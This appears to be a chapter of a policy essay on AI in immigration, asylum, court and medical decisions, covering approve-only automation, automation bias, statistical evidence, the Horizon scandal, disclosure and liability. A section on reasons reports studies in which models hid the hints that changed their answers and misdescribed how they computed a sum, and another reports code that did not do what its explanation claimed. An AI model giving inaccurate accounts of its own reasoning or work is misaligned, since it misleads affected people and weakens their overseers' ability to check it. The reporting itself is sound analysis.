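Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses approve-only automation for some applications. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, none of its systems can refuse an application or recommend that an officer refuse it. The system sorts incoming files and approves the eligibility part of the straightforward ones, and officers assess everything else. IRCC began using this method in 2018 for visitor visa applications from China and India, extended it to the rest of the world in 2022, and also uses it for spouses and partners.

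Under this arrangement, the system can make only the less harmful kind of mistake. A wrongly approved visitor may overstay, but the system can't keep a family apart on its own. Officers also get more time for difficult files. Letting the system refuse people on its own is far riskier. Hoffmann describes a lawsuit alleging that the US insurer UnitedHealth used AI to deny elderly patients necessary care, and that nine in ten of the denials they appealed were reversed. Most of the patients may never have appealed, so this doesn't show that 90% of all the denials were wrong, but patients who were too ill to appeal went without care.

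The weakness is that officers may treat a file's referral to them as evidence against the applicant. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 applicants deserve a visa and the system approves 600 of those 900. Officers then review the other 400 files, of which 100 are weak. The share of weak files they see rises from one in ten to one in four, which may make them more suspicious of every applicant.

If officers used to refuse 5% of 900 deserving applicants, they wrongly refused 45 people. If suspicion raises that rate to 10% for the 300 deserving applicants they still review, they will wrongly refuse 30. The system looks like a success because the total has fallen, and it would exceed 45 only if officers wrongly refused more than 15% of the 300. But each of those 300 people is twice as likely to be wrongly refused as before, perhaps only because they have an unusual job or come from a country with few past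 applicants.

IRCC trains its officers not to treat a file as bad because a system didn't approve it. The studies of automation bias suggest that training alone is a weak defence. A stronger one is to send officers some files that the system would have approved, without marking them. Officers could then infer less from receiving a file, and the department could check whether they treat these applicants fairly. IRCC already withholds some information from the officers who decide. It doesn't directly show them the results of a separate tool that looks for patterns in past fraud.

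A model that is barred from recommending refusal can also still cause one. According to the briefing note, IRCC doesn't allow generative AI to support decisions on applications, but the department's tools include generative AI "for creating summaries". If a summary leaves out three years of an applicant's work experience, the officer may refuse the application even though the model never recommended it. Kémy Adé's refusal letter, which included duties from the wrong job, is a reason to question how well the department enforces its rule against using generative AI to support decisions.

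Asylum would be a harder test than visitor visas. The UK check described earlier found that most of the grants it examined lacked enough evidence, so a model trained on past grants might learn to approve poorly supported claims. Once a system can grant asylum alone, dishonest advisers will try to find out which stories it accepts. An office could start with groups whose danger depends mostly on nationality, which the office can verify, and have people investigate a random sample of the approvals.

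### Exclude, assist or decide

Open Rights Group wants AI out of immigration decisions altogether. It argues that people whose safety depends on their own account are owed an official who reads it, and that a model's mistakes will harm applicants who can't see or correct them. The broader argument for a right to a human decision is that a person who may lose custody of a child or the right to stay in a country should be able to appeal to someone who can be persuaded and who is accountable for the result. This argument doesn't depend on error rates, so if it is right, a more accurate model would not remove the need for a human decision.

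This argument explains why people might feel insulted by a machine's decision even if the machine were perfectly consistent. But the right to a human decision guarantees less than it seems to, since the interviewers who told asylum seekers to keep their answers short were human. The right may also lengthen the wait for people already living with uncertainty.

Most regulators and courts would let the model assist a person who decides. The EU reasons in *Recital 61* that AI used to help judges needs strict conditions because bias, errors and opacity threaten the right to a fair trial. Supporters want the model's speed, but want to leave the decision, and the blame for a bad one, with someone who can phone the hospital or question a witness. This works only if that person really checks the model's output. If reviewers catch only a third of the errors, as the doctors answering patients' messages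 did, they provide much less protection than regulators assume.

Supporters of autonomous medical care argue that patients are already being misdiagnosed, and that requiring doctors to review a model's answers harms patients if the model makes fewer mistakes than doctors do and their review makes its answers worse. Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, has made a related suggestion about courts. According to Eastern Eye, he said people might come to prefer justice from machines because it would be much quicker and cheaper than waiting for a judge.

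He may well be right about a dispute over an unpaid invoice. Both sides mainly want an answer, and they could agree to a machine's decision while keeping the right to a human appeal. An asylum seeker who accepts a machine's decision because the alternative is two more years of waiting has much less choice. A preference for speed also doesn't show that the fast answer is correct, and correctness matters more when the loser faces removal to a dangerous country.

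### Five questions for sorting tasks

These positions conflict less when they are applied to a particular task instead of a whole field. Open Rights Group could accept a tool that books interviews, and few supporters of autonomous medicine want a model to decide custody. Their disagreements suggest five questions to ask about each task.

The first is how bad the worst likely error is and whether anyone can undo it. The direction of the decision matters, as it does with approve-only automation, because sending a patient to hospital carries very different risks from telling the same patient to stay at home.

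Next, someone has to be able to check the answer against something better than another opinion. Records of what happened later aren't always enough. Suppose a child-abuse hotline investigates 80% of calls about families with a certain history. With an investigation and services, 10% of the children later come to harm, and without them 40% do. The recorded rate of harm is then

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%.

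A model trained on these records will estimate the risk for such families at 16%. The worker deciding whether to close a call needs the 40% figure, because closing the call means the family gets no help. The model could predict the records perfectly and still lead workers to close the calls where an investigation would do the most good.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether language models avoid this mistake when asked to code such a risk tool. The fix is to train only on families that workers did not investigate, which works if the records include whatever made workers treat those families differently. Without a hint, the six older models never avoided the mistake in the child-welfare task, and the five newer ones avoided it in 23% of their responses. In another 57% of the newer models' responses, the explanation acknowledged the problem but the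 code didn't fix it. Nearly all the responses were right when the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the method, so an agency needs someone who knows to ask for the fix.

The third question is whether the outcome depends on believing someone or showing mercy. No test can settle whether a frightened woman is telling the truth, or how much a defendant's remorse should count, the way a lab test can settle whether a blood sample contains alcohol.

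The next consideration is whether the affected person can see the output and challenge it before it takes effect. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses a system. Ji argues that it matters more whether the person subject to the judgment can "understand, question, and reshape" it. That person is often also the best placed to catch errors. Tomas, for example, would notice the words "drug-related episode" at once.

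The last question is how badly people make the decision without the model. As with the referral threshold, carelessness in an office is a reason to rely more on a model only if somebody has measured how well both the office and the model perform.

These answers suggest excluding the model when an error would be grave and a reviewer would have nothing reliable to check the model's output against, especially if the decision involves credibility or mercy. Human review makes sense when an error would be grave but a reviewer could catch it by checking the record. A model can be used alone when its mistakes are minor or easy to reverse, or when tests against known answers show that it does better than the people who would otherwise decide.

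| Task | Worst likely error | Can someone check it? | Credibility or mercy? | Can the person contest it in time? | Human alternative | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find cyclists in hours of police video | Missed lead | Yes, by watching the clips | No | Usually, before trial | Weeks of viewing, or no search | Alone, to find clips but not to rule anyone out |
| Write an officer's account of using force | Wrongful charge | Only partly, from video | Yes | Often too late | The officer writes it | Exclude |
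| Recommend a sentence | Years too long in prison | No | Yes | Only if the court discloses it | Inconsistent | Exclude |
| Build a timeline of a family court file | Missed evidence | Yes, with page references | No | Yes, if both parents get it | Slow | Human review |
| Recommend where a child should live | Lost years, or danger | No | Often both | Only if the court discloses it | Uneven, hard to measure | Exclude |
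| Approve eligibility for a routine visa | Overstay | Partly, later | Rarely | Not needed for an approval | Slow | Alone, approvals only |
| Summarise an asylum interview | Wrongful refusal | Yes, from the transcript | Indirectly | Only if the office shares it | Rushed reading | Human review |
| Judge whether an asylum seeker is credible | Removal to danger | Rarely | Yes | Mostly on appeal | Inconsistent | Exclude |
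| Send a patient to emergency care | Wasted trip | Yes, within hours | No | Yes, by not going | Often a guess | Alone |
| Tell a patient to stay at home | Death | Yes, but perhaps too late | No | Only if they suspect an error | From a nurse's call to nothing | Human review if anyone is available |
| Renew a low-risk prescription | Side effects, usually reversible | Yes, with the full record | No | Yes | Delay, missed doses | Alone, after a staged trial |

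The entry on staying at home shows how much the available human help can matter. If a nurse can call back within the hour, the patient should wait for the nurse. If nobody can, a well-tested model is probably better than a guess, as long as its advice includes the symptoms that would mean it no longer applies.

Barring the model from drafting the officer's account is stricter than California's law, which allows AI drafts with disclosure, but it follows from the Canadian tribunal's reason for its ban. Once the officer has written the account, a model could still correct the spelling or flag a missing time for the first use of force.

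### A hard case: summarising an asylum interview

Open Rights Group makes a strong case for excluding the model here. A summary that leaves something out can make a truthful account look inconsistent, and specialists in Britain failed a worrying number of the summaries they checked.

In asylum work, a model's summary can be checked against its source, unlike a judgment about credibility. Page references would let a caseworker check its claims quickly, and the applicant or a lawyer can catch omissions the caseworker misses. Few tasks in asylum work are this easy to check, which is a reason to try proper review before abandoning the summaries.

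A ban also wouldn't guarantee careful reading, and some caseworkers had already used forbidden chatbots. An official tool at least leaves a record an auditor can examine.

The Home Office's summary tool needs full human review, which current practice doesn't ensure. Caseworkers should form their own view from the transcript before reading the summary, and the applicant should receive a copy of the summary in time to correct it. If these steps use up most of the time saved in the pilot, the office should drop the tool, because it would save much time only if caseworkers relied on its summaries without checking them.

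### A hard case: recommending a sentence

One objection to excluding the model from sentencing is that judges are inconsistent and some of their biases are well documented. A model's recommendation would give every judge the same starting point, the defence could challenge it in open court, and the judge could still depart from it. EU law would allow this as a high-risk use with human oversight.

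The judge would have nothing to check the recommendation against. If the model suggests 30 months and the right sentence is 24, nothing in the file will show that. As in custody cases, a court can't plant errors to test its judges. Measuring agreement with past sentences is a poor substitute, because in the Chinese study greater agreement was associated with more bias.

Published sentencing guidelines are a better tool than a model for a legislature that wants consistent sentences. Both give every judge a common starting point, but only guidelines let a defendant read the rules, a lawyer argue that a factor doesn't apply, and voters object if the sentences are too harsh on one group.

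Some people would exclude the model even if it were demonstrably fair, because they believe mercy means something only when it comes from a person who could have withheld it. The argument about checking doesn't depend on this moral claim, which a defendant facing a notoriously harsh judge may reasonably reject and prefer the model.

A model can still help a judge without recommending a sentence. After the judge has written down a provisional sentence and the reasons for it, a model could search for comparable cases or flag that the draft omits the defendant's guilty plea. The judge can check either result in a few minutes by opening the cases or the file.

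## Accountability when the model is mostly right

Suppose an asylum office's caseworkers get 94% of decisions right and a new model gets 98% right. Over 10,000 claims, the number of wrong decisions would fall from 600 to 200. That is a good reason to adopt the model, and an office that turned it down would be choosing to decide 400 more claims wrongly.

But it gives no reason to the other 200. If one of them asks why the office refused her, the office can truthfully answer, "we are right 98% of the time," but that would be just as true if she were a genuine refugee. She needs to know what in her case led to the refusal and to have a way to show that it is wrong.

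### Can a statistic prove a case against one person?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen posed a version of this problem in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers issued no tickets, so nobody can tell who climbed over the fence. They pick a spectator at random and sue him for the price of admission. A civil court normally accepts a claim that is more likely than not to be true. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%, so it seems he should lose. By the same reasoning, the organisers could win against all thousand spectators, including the 499 who paid.

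Raising the percentage doesn't remove the problem. If only 20 people had paid, the probability that Alan climbed the fence would be 98%, and a judgment against him would still seem unfair. Now go back to the first rodeo and suppose that a witness identifies Alan as a gatecrasher. Witnesses like her correctly identify 90% of gatecrashers and wrongly identify 10% of the people who paid. The probability that Alan climbed the fence is then

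(0.501 × 0.9) / (0.501 × 0.9 + 0.499 × 0.1) ≈ 90%.

Most courts would much rather rely on the witness than on the head count at the second rodeo, although her evidence leaves a 10% chance of error and the head count leaves only 2%.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) explain the difference by *sensitivity*. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If Alan had paid, the witness probably wouldn't have picked him out, but the head count would have been almost exactly the same. They also argue that if courts ruled on head counts, Alan would have less reason to pay, because he would lose whether or not he paid.

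Other scholars, including Frederick Schauer, reply that all evidence is statistical. We trust a witness because people in her position are usually right, and a DNA match is convincing only because very few people share the same profile. On this view, a court that prefers a witness to more accurate statistics chooses to make more mistakes.

The reply is right about where our trust in evidence comes from. But DNA evidence is also sensitive in a way that even an accurate head count is not, because the profile almost certainly wouldn't match if someone else had left the sample.

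A language model can produce either kind of evidence. It might recommend supervised visits for Tomas because it read the teacher's note on page 31 and missed the blood test on page 203, or because fathers whose files mention drugs usually get supervised visits. The second reason is much closer to suing Alan over a head count. Tomas can't tell from the model's track record which of these happened, because a model that is right 98% of the time could make the same recommendation for either reason.

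How much this matters depends on the decision. A doctor who orders a scan because 5% of patients with certain symptoms have a blood clot does no injustice to the other 95%. But someone who tells a woman that she lied about armed men, because most people with similar stories are lying, does her an injustice.

### Horizon: software that usually worked

In 1999, the UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon handled most transactions correctly, but faults sometimes made it look as if money was missing. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, make up the shortfalls, and it prosecuted many of them. Courts convicted more than 900 people on the basis of Horizon data.

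One of them was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. In 2010 a jury found her guilty of stealing about £74,000, and a judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal cleared her in 2021.

Software that is nearly always right can still be wrong in most of the cases that reach a court. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a month and Horizon wrongly shows a shortfall in 1 balance in 1,000. That makes 144 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 100, 59% of all shortfalls are the software's fault. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to any rare accusation. The court in Misra's case needed to know how often a shortfall like hers meant theft, which can't be worked out from Horizon's overall reliability alone.

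The law made that question harder to raise. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. In 1995 the Post Office told the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, that this rule was "somewhat onerous", as Computer Weekly later revealed. Mason recounts in *Evidence from computers* that the Law Commission concluded in 1997 that section 69 served "no useful purpose". Parliament later repealed it, and courts fell back on an older presumption that machines were in order at the relevant time unless there was evidence to the contrary.

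Mason argues that this reversed the burden of proof in practice. The prosecutor produced a Horizon record showing money was missing, and the court could assume the computer had been working. The subpostmaster then had to find evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records. According to *The Data Bill*, a Computer Weekly article by a member of the House of Lords, the defendants could only point to the shortfalls they had experienced. The prosecution was using those same shortfalls as evidence of theft.

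Not everyone blames the presumption that computers are reliable. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case in which anyone quoted the presumption against a subpostmaster. The Justice Gap points out that admitting a record as evidence doesn't prove it accurate, and asks why defence lawyers didn't challenge the records more successfully. The UK government's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the scandal partly to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence.

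These are good reasons to think abolishing the presumption wouldn't have been enough. But the presumption can do harm even when nobody cites it. If prosecutors don't have to show that a system works, they have less reason to ask for its error records, and a defence lawyer may not know the records exist.

### Where the reform stands

The presumption is still in place. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on it in January 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Lawal, Paul and colleagues argued in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (2025) that the prosecution should have to prove reliability and that courts should examine AI output especially closely.

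In March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have abolished the presumption (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Courts could have admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, said that France, Germany and India had stricter rules and that their criminal courts still functioned.

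Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister planned to deal with the problem through court rules instead. Baroness Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked for a closer look at the presumption itself, according to Parallel Parliament. In May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) describe the draft as a way to promote compliance with existing law on hearsay and computer evidence.

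The committee worried about making someone prove in every case that a computer worked. That is reasonable, since phone records and card payments turn up in a huge number of trials. But the amendment would have let in unchallenged records as before, so it would have required proof mainly where there was a real dispute.

Language models add a problem that neither version addresses. The presumption concerns whether a machine was working properly, which makes sense for a speed camera. But a language model may be working properly when it adds a false detail to a witness statement, because it produces false details the same way it produces accurate ones. A court would therefore learn very little about whether the statement was accurate from proof that the software was running normally.

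### What the person needs to see

The first requirement is that an office tell people when it has used a model. Otherwise they don't know to look for the errors that models make. The defendant in Esquel would never have learned of the chatbot if the judge had deleted one line. A general warning that an office "may use AI" doesn't help much, because people will learn to ignore it. A useful notice would identify the tool and what it did, such as summarising the applicant's interview on 4 March.

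The person also needs access to whatever the tool produced. Asylum applicants in Britain can't correct their interview summaries, because they never see them. With access, people could challenge a language model's output more easily than they could challenge Horizon's. Misra couldn't find a software fault by looking at her accounts, but an asylum seeker needs no technical knowledge to see that a summary has left out her brother.

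Officials might object that sharing every draft would expose private deliberations and start arguments over wording. They could avoid most of this by treating summaries of the evidence differently from a judge's rough notes about how to decide. The office should share the summaries because they describe a record that the person is usually entitled to see. The notes can stay private, but if a model drafted them, the judge should disclose that.

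When a model has searched a large collection of documents, the defence needs to see the instructions and search criteria as well as the output. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* describes a hypothetical fraud investigation with five million documents. A prosecutor's system might find every message containing "fraud" or "fake" but miss a dull email that would clear the defendant. The defence can't spot that error in the results, because the email isn't in them. If it knows how the search was done, it can ask for a different one.

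Accountability depends on records. An office should keep the documents and instructions the model received, its output, the model's version and any changes a person made. Without these records, nobody can tell whether an error came from the model or the official. The Australian child-protection department had this problem because it couldn't see what its staff had typed into ChatGPT.

The office also has to keep these records for a long time. Misra waited more than ten years for the Court of Appeal to clear her, and a child may want to understand a custody order after growing up. By then the developer will probably have withdrawn the model, so the office can't count on running it again. The records would contain very sensitive information, so the office would need to restrict who can open them.

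### Reasons that really drove the decision

A person who gets no reasons can't tell which part of a decision to challenge. H.C.'s mother asked the judge in Fresno for the reasons for the ruling and never received them. False reasons can be worse, because people then gather the wrong evidence. If a refusal letter cites a missing identity card, an applicant may spend months obtaining one when the real cause was a mistranslated date.

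*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

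The clerk who types "given the father's drug use" gives the model a hint of this kind. The model might recommend supervised visits because the clerk assumed the father uses drugs, then explain the recommendation in three paragraphs about the child's need for stability.

Models can also be wrong about their own methods when nobody has given them a hint. Another Anthropic paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The answer was correct and the explanation was plausible, but the model hadn't used that method.

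Other evidence is more encouraging. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and checked whether they argued for the same answer to both. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself this way in 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 0.04% when it reasoned at length. The research group METR (2025) found that when a hint was too complicated to use without working through it in writing, the models' reasoning nearly always revealed it. Written reasoning may therefore be fairly informative about a long calculation of benefits, but it is less trustworthy for a quick impression, such as whether an account sounds credible.

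All these models are now old, and newer ones may be more or less faithful. If the provider hides a model's reasoning, an outsider can't check how faithful it is. Even if the reasoning were visible, a refusal letter would be a separate text that the model wrote afterwards.

An office can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. If the letter gives the late mention of a second visit as the reason for refusal, the office can move that mention to the first interview and run the case again 20 times. If 19 of those runs still end in refusal, the late mention probably didn't cause it. In 2025, the EU's highest court suggested a similar comparison for fully automated decisions. The case involved an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract after a credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an explanation of how a system actually used their data, and it suggested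 that the explanation could include how different data would have changed the result.

People also give reasons for their decisions that aren't the real ones. But a caseworker who has read the transcript and written the reasons can at least answer questions about them, and can change the decision if the answers are inadequate. One who has adopted a model's reasons may not know why the late mention mattered.

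### Someone who can change the result

If Tomas receives an order containing "drug-related episode", the quickest remedy is to tell someone to look at page 203. That works only if the order names a person who can open the file and correct the mistake. Otherwise, he may get a standard reply from somebody who can see the decision but can't change it. The named person also needs to be able to suspend the order while checking, because otherwise Leo will still lose his weekends.

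Some mistakes will get past this step, so people need an appeal that re-examines the facts. An appeal court that considers only whether the written reasons make legal sense can leave an invented fact uncorrected. The appeal judge should start from the interview transcript or the medical record, and shouldn't use the same model to summarise it, because the second summary could omit the same detail.

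Even a good appeals process leaves many errors uncorrected. Suppose that all 200 wrong decisions in the opening example are refusals. If half of the 200 people appeal and fresh hearings correct 80% of their cases, 80 people win and 120 are still wrongly refused. Some of the 120 will have had no lawyer, and others will have left the country before their deadline.

### Reopening every affected case

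When an appeal uncovers a fault in a model, the office should look for everyone else the fault affected. In the earlier example, a model misreads a dialect spoken by 2% of asylum applicants, which would affect about 1,400 people across 70,000 summaries. Correcting the decision only for the woman who appealed would leave the others with summaries the office now knows are faulty.

An office first has to notice the pattern, and a small random audit can easily miss it. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose grouping errors by the skill involved instead of by task. In their example, a hospital uses one model for summaries of hospital stays, consultation notes and discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in each, but too rarely to cause alarm. Together, the reports show that the model drops information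 when the input is too long. The hospital can then fix all three uses at once. Grouping errors this way requires logs that are consistent across departments.

The British courts have dealt badly with a fault in their own software. The fault made evidence disappear or appear to have disappeared, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, writes that it affected over 600 cases, and that the courts service did not tell the people involved because it thought telling them would "cause more harm than good". Perhaps most of them had lost nothing, but they were better placed to judge that than the organisation whose software had failed.

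Horizon eventually led to a much more generous response. In 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds of convictions, so each person did not have to appeal. The government accepted that this would clear some guilty people. By then many of the subpostmasters were old or had died, and few still trusted the courts or the Post Office enough to start another case.

People convicted because of Capture, an earlier Post Office system that ran from floppy disks, have had to wait longer. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the first of these cases was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it, according to Parallel Parliament. The woman convicted in that case had died, and her elderly husband was still waiting. There were fewer than 30 such cases, so the Post Office could hardly argue that there were too many to review.

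Reopening a case can also do harm. An asylum office that reviewed every grant after finding a fault would frighten refugees who had settled years earlier, so it should normally reopen only the refusals. A family court has no equally safe choice. If Leo has lived under the wrong order for three years, changing it may upset him again. The court could tell both parents about the fault and let either ask for a new hearing, rather than replace the order automatically.

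### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist M. C. Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest human. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve was stuck open, but an indicator showed the operators only whether the system had sent the command to close it. Much of the early blame fell on the operators for not realising the valve was open.

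The subpostmasters were in the same position. They used Horizon directly, their contracts made them responsible for shortfalls, and they couldn't see inside the software. A caseworker who signs a refusal after reading a faulty summary is somewhat better placed because the transcript is available. But if the office allows ten minutes for a 50-page transcript, disciplining the caseworker will help keep a bad arrangement in place.

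In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders containing AI errors. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the results of earlier cases. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order misquoted the law and named people unconnected to the case.

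The judges explained the errors in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who published the letters in October. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against office policy, and that the opinion had gone out before the usual checks. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that the court had published an early draft without its normal review. Neals put his office's AI policy in writing. Wingate began requiring a second reviewer and printed copies of every case an order cites.

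These letters were more open than many institutions manage, and the new checks are sensible. But the letters put the immediate fault on an intern, a clerk and a missed review step. An intern's research has no legal force until a judge issues an order based on it. If a draft can become a court order before the judge has checked it, the main problem is how the office releases orders, which the judge controls. The people in the Mississippi case also waited about three months to learn that AI had played a part, and found out only after a senator asked questions.

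The problem hasn't gone away. Matthewman (2026), another US judge, wrote in November that it would be "a very bad day indeed" for a judge to discover such errors in an order already entered. The errors would do more harm to someone who had lost because of them than to the judge.

### Feeling responsible without a real choice

A reviewer with no real choice may stop feeling responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Participants saw six possible actions each time, but for some groups an AI system blocked all but four, two or one of them. Every action in the last emergency led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

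People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the last three groups did not differ significantly. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone.

Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ significantly between the groups. The results for the AI are less clear, because the paper's summary reports no change while its detailed results show a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. So it would be risky to conclude that people simply transferred their own share of the blame to the machine.

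The group with one option also made the best decisions in the first nine emergencies, because the AI always left the correct action available. Cutting the options from six to two didn't significantly improve accuracy. If a system were that reliable, removing the choice would save drones and leave a supervisor with nothing useful to do. Calling the system autonomous and holding its operator responsible would then be more honest than keeping a person there to press the button.

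The participants weren't professionals and nobody could get hurt, so asylum caseworkers might react differently. Feeling responsible is also different from being responsible. Still, an office that gives its staff a single "approve" button shouldn't expect signing off to make them feel responsible for the result.

### Who pays

Doctors can be liable for negligence if they follow bad AI advice that a reasonable doctor would have questioned, or if they ignore good advice. They may worry more about the second risk. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine being jurors in a case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI system had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. A doctor who knows this has a reason to go along with the AI even when it looks wrong, which makes human review less useful.

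Lawyers face fines, professional discipline and claims from their clients, as the cases of invented precedents and testimony show. A person harmed by a judge's order usually can't sue the judge for damages. In the United States, judges have immunity for their rulings, so the remedy is an appeal and, for serious misconduct, discipline.

Suing a public agency can also be difficult. Courts can cancel an unlawful refusal and order a new decision, but they often don't compensate people for the lost time. Individual officials may face consequences only much later. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that a former Post Office general counsel faces a disciplinary tribunal for allegedly failing to cooperate with the Horizon inquiry. The allegation doesn't concern the prosecutions, which the police and the solicitors' regulator are still investigating.

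Developers have mostly protected themselves by contract. CrowdStrike, whose software crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, supplied it "as is" and without a warranty. Thimbleby quotes these terms and notes that AI products come with similar ones. Courts have presumed that software is reliable even though its sellers don't guarantee it.

This is beginning to change in Europe. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a defect seems likely but the technology makes it excessively hard to prove, a court can presume it exists. The subpostmasters faced almost the reverse. However, the rules cover harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data. They would help a patient harmed by a faulty system's advice to stay at home, but probably not Tomas, who has lost time with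 his son.

Making the agency pay for wrong decisions would give it a stronger reason to choose a good model and allow enough time for review. In the earlier example, an error did 100 units of harm and a referral cost 2, so the model needed to be 98% accurate to decide alone. If the agency bears only 10 of those 100 units, an 80% accurate model looks good enough to it. If it has to pay for all 100, it has reason to require 98% again. The agency could then recover some of the money from a developer whose product was defective.

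Compensation should be the same whether a person or a model made the mistake. If an agency had to pay only for the model's errors, it could save money by going back to caseworkers who make three times as many.
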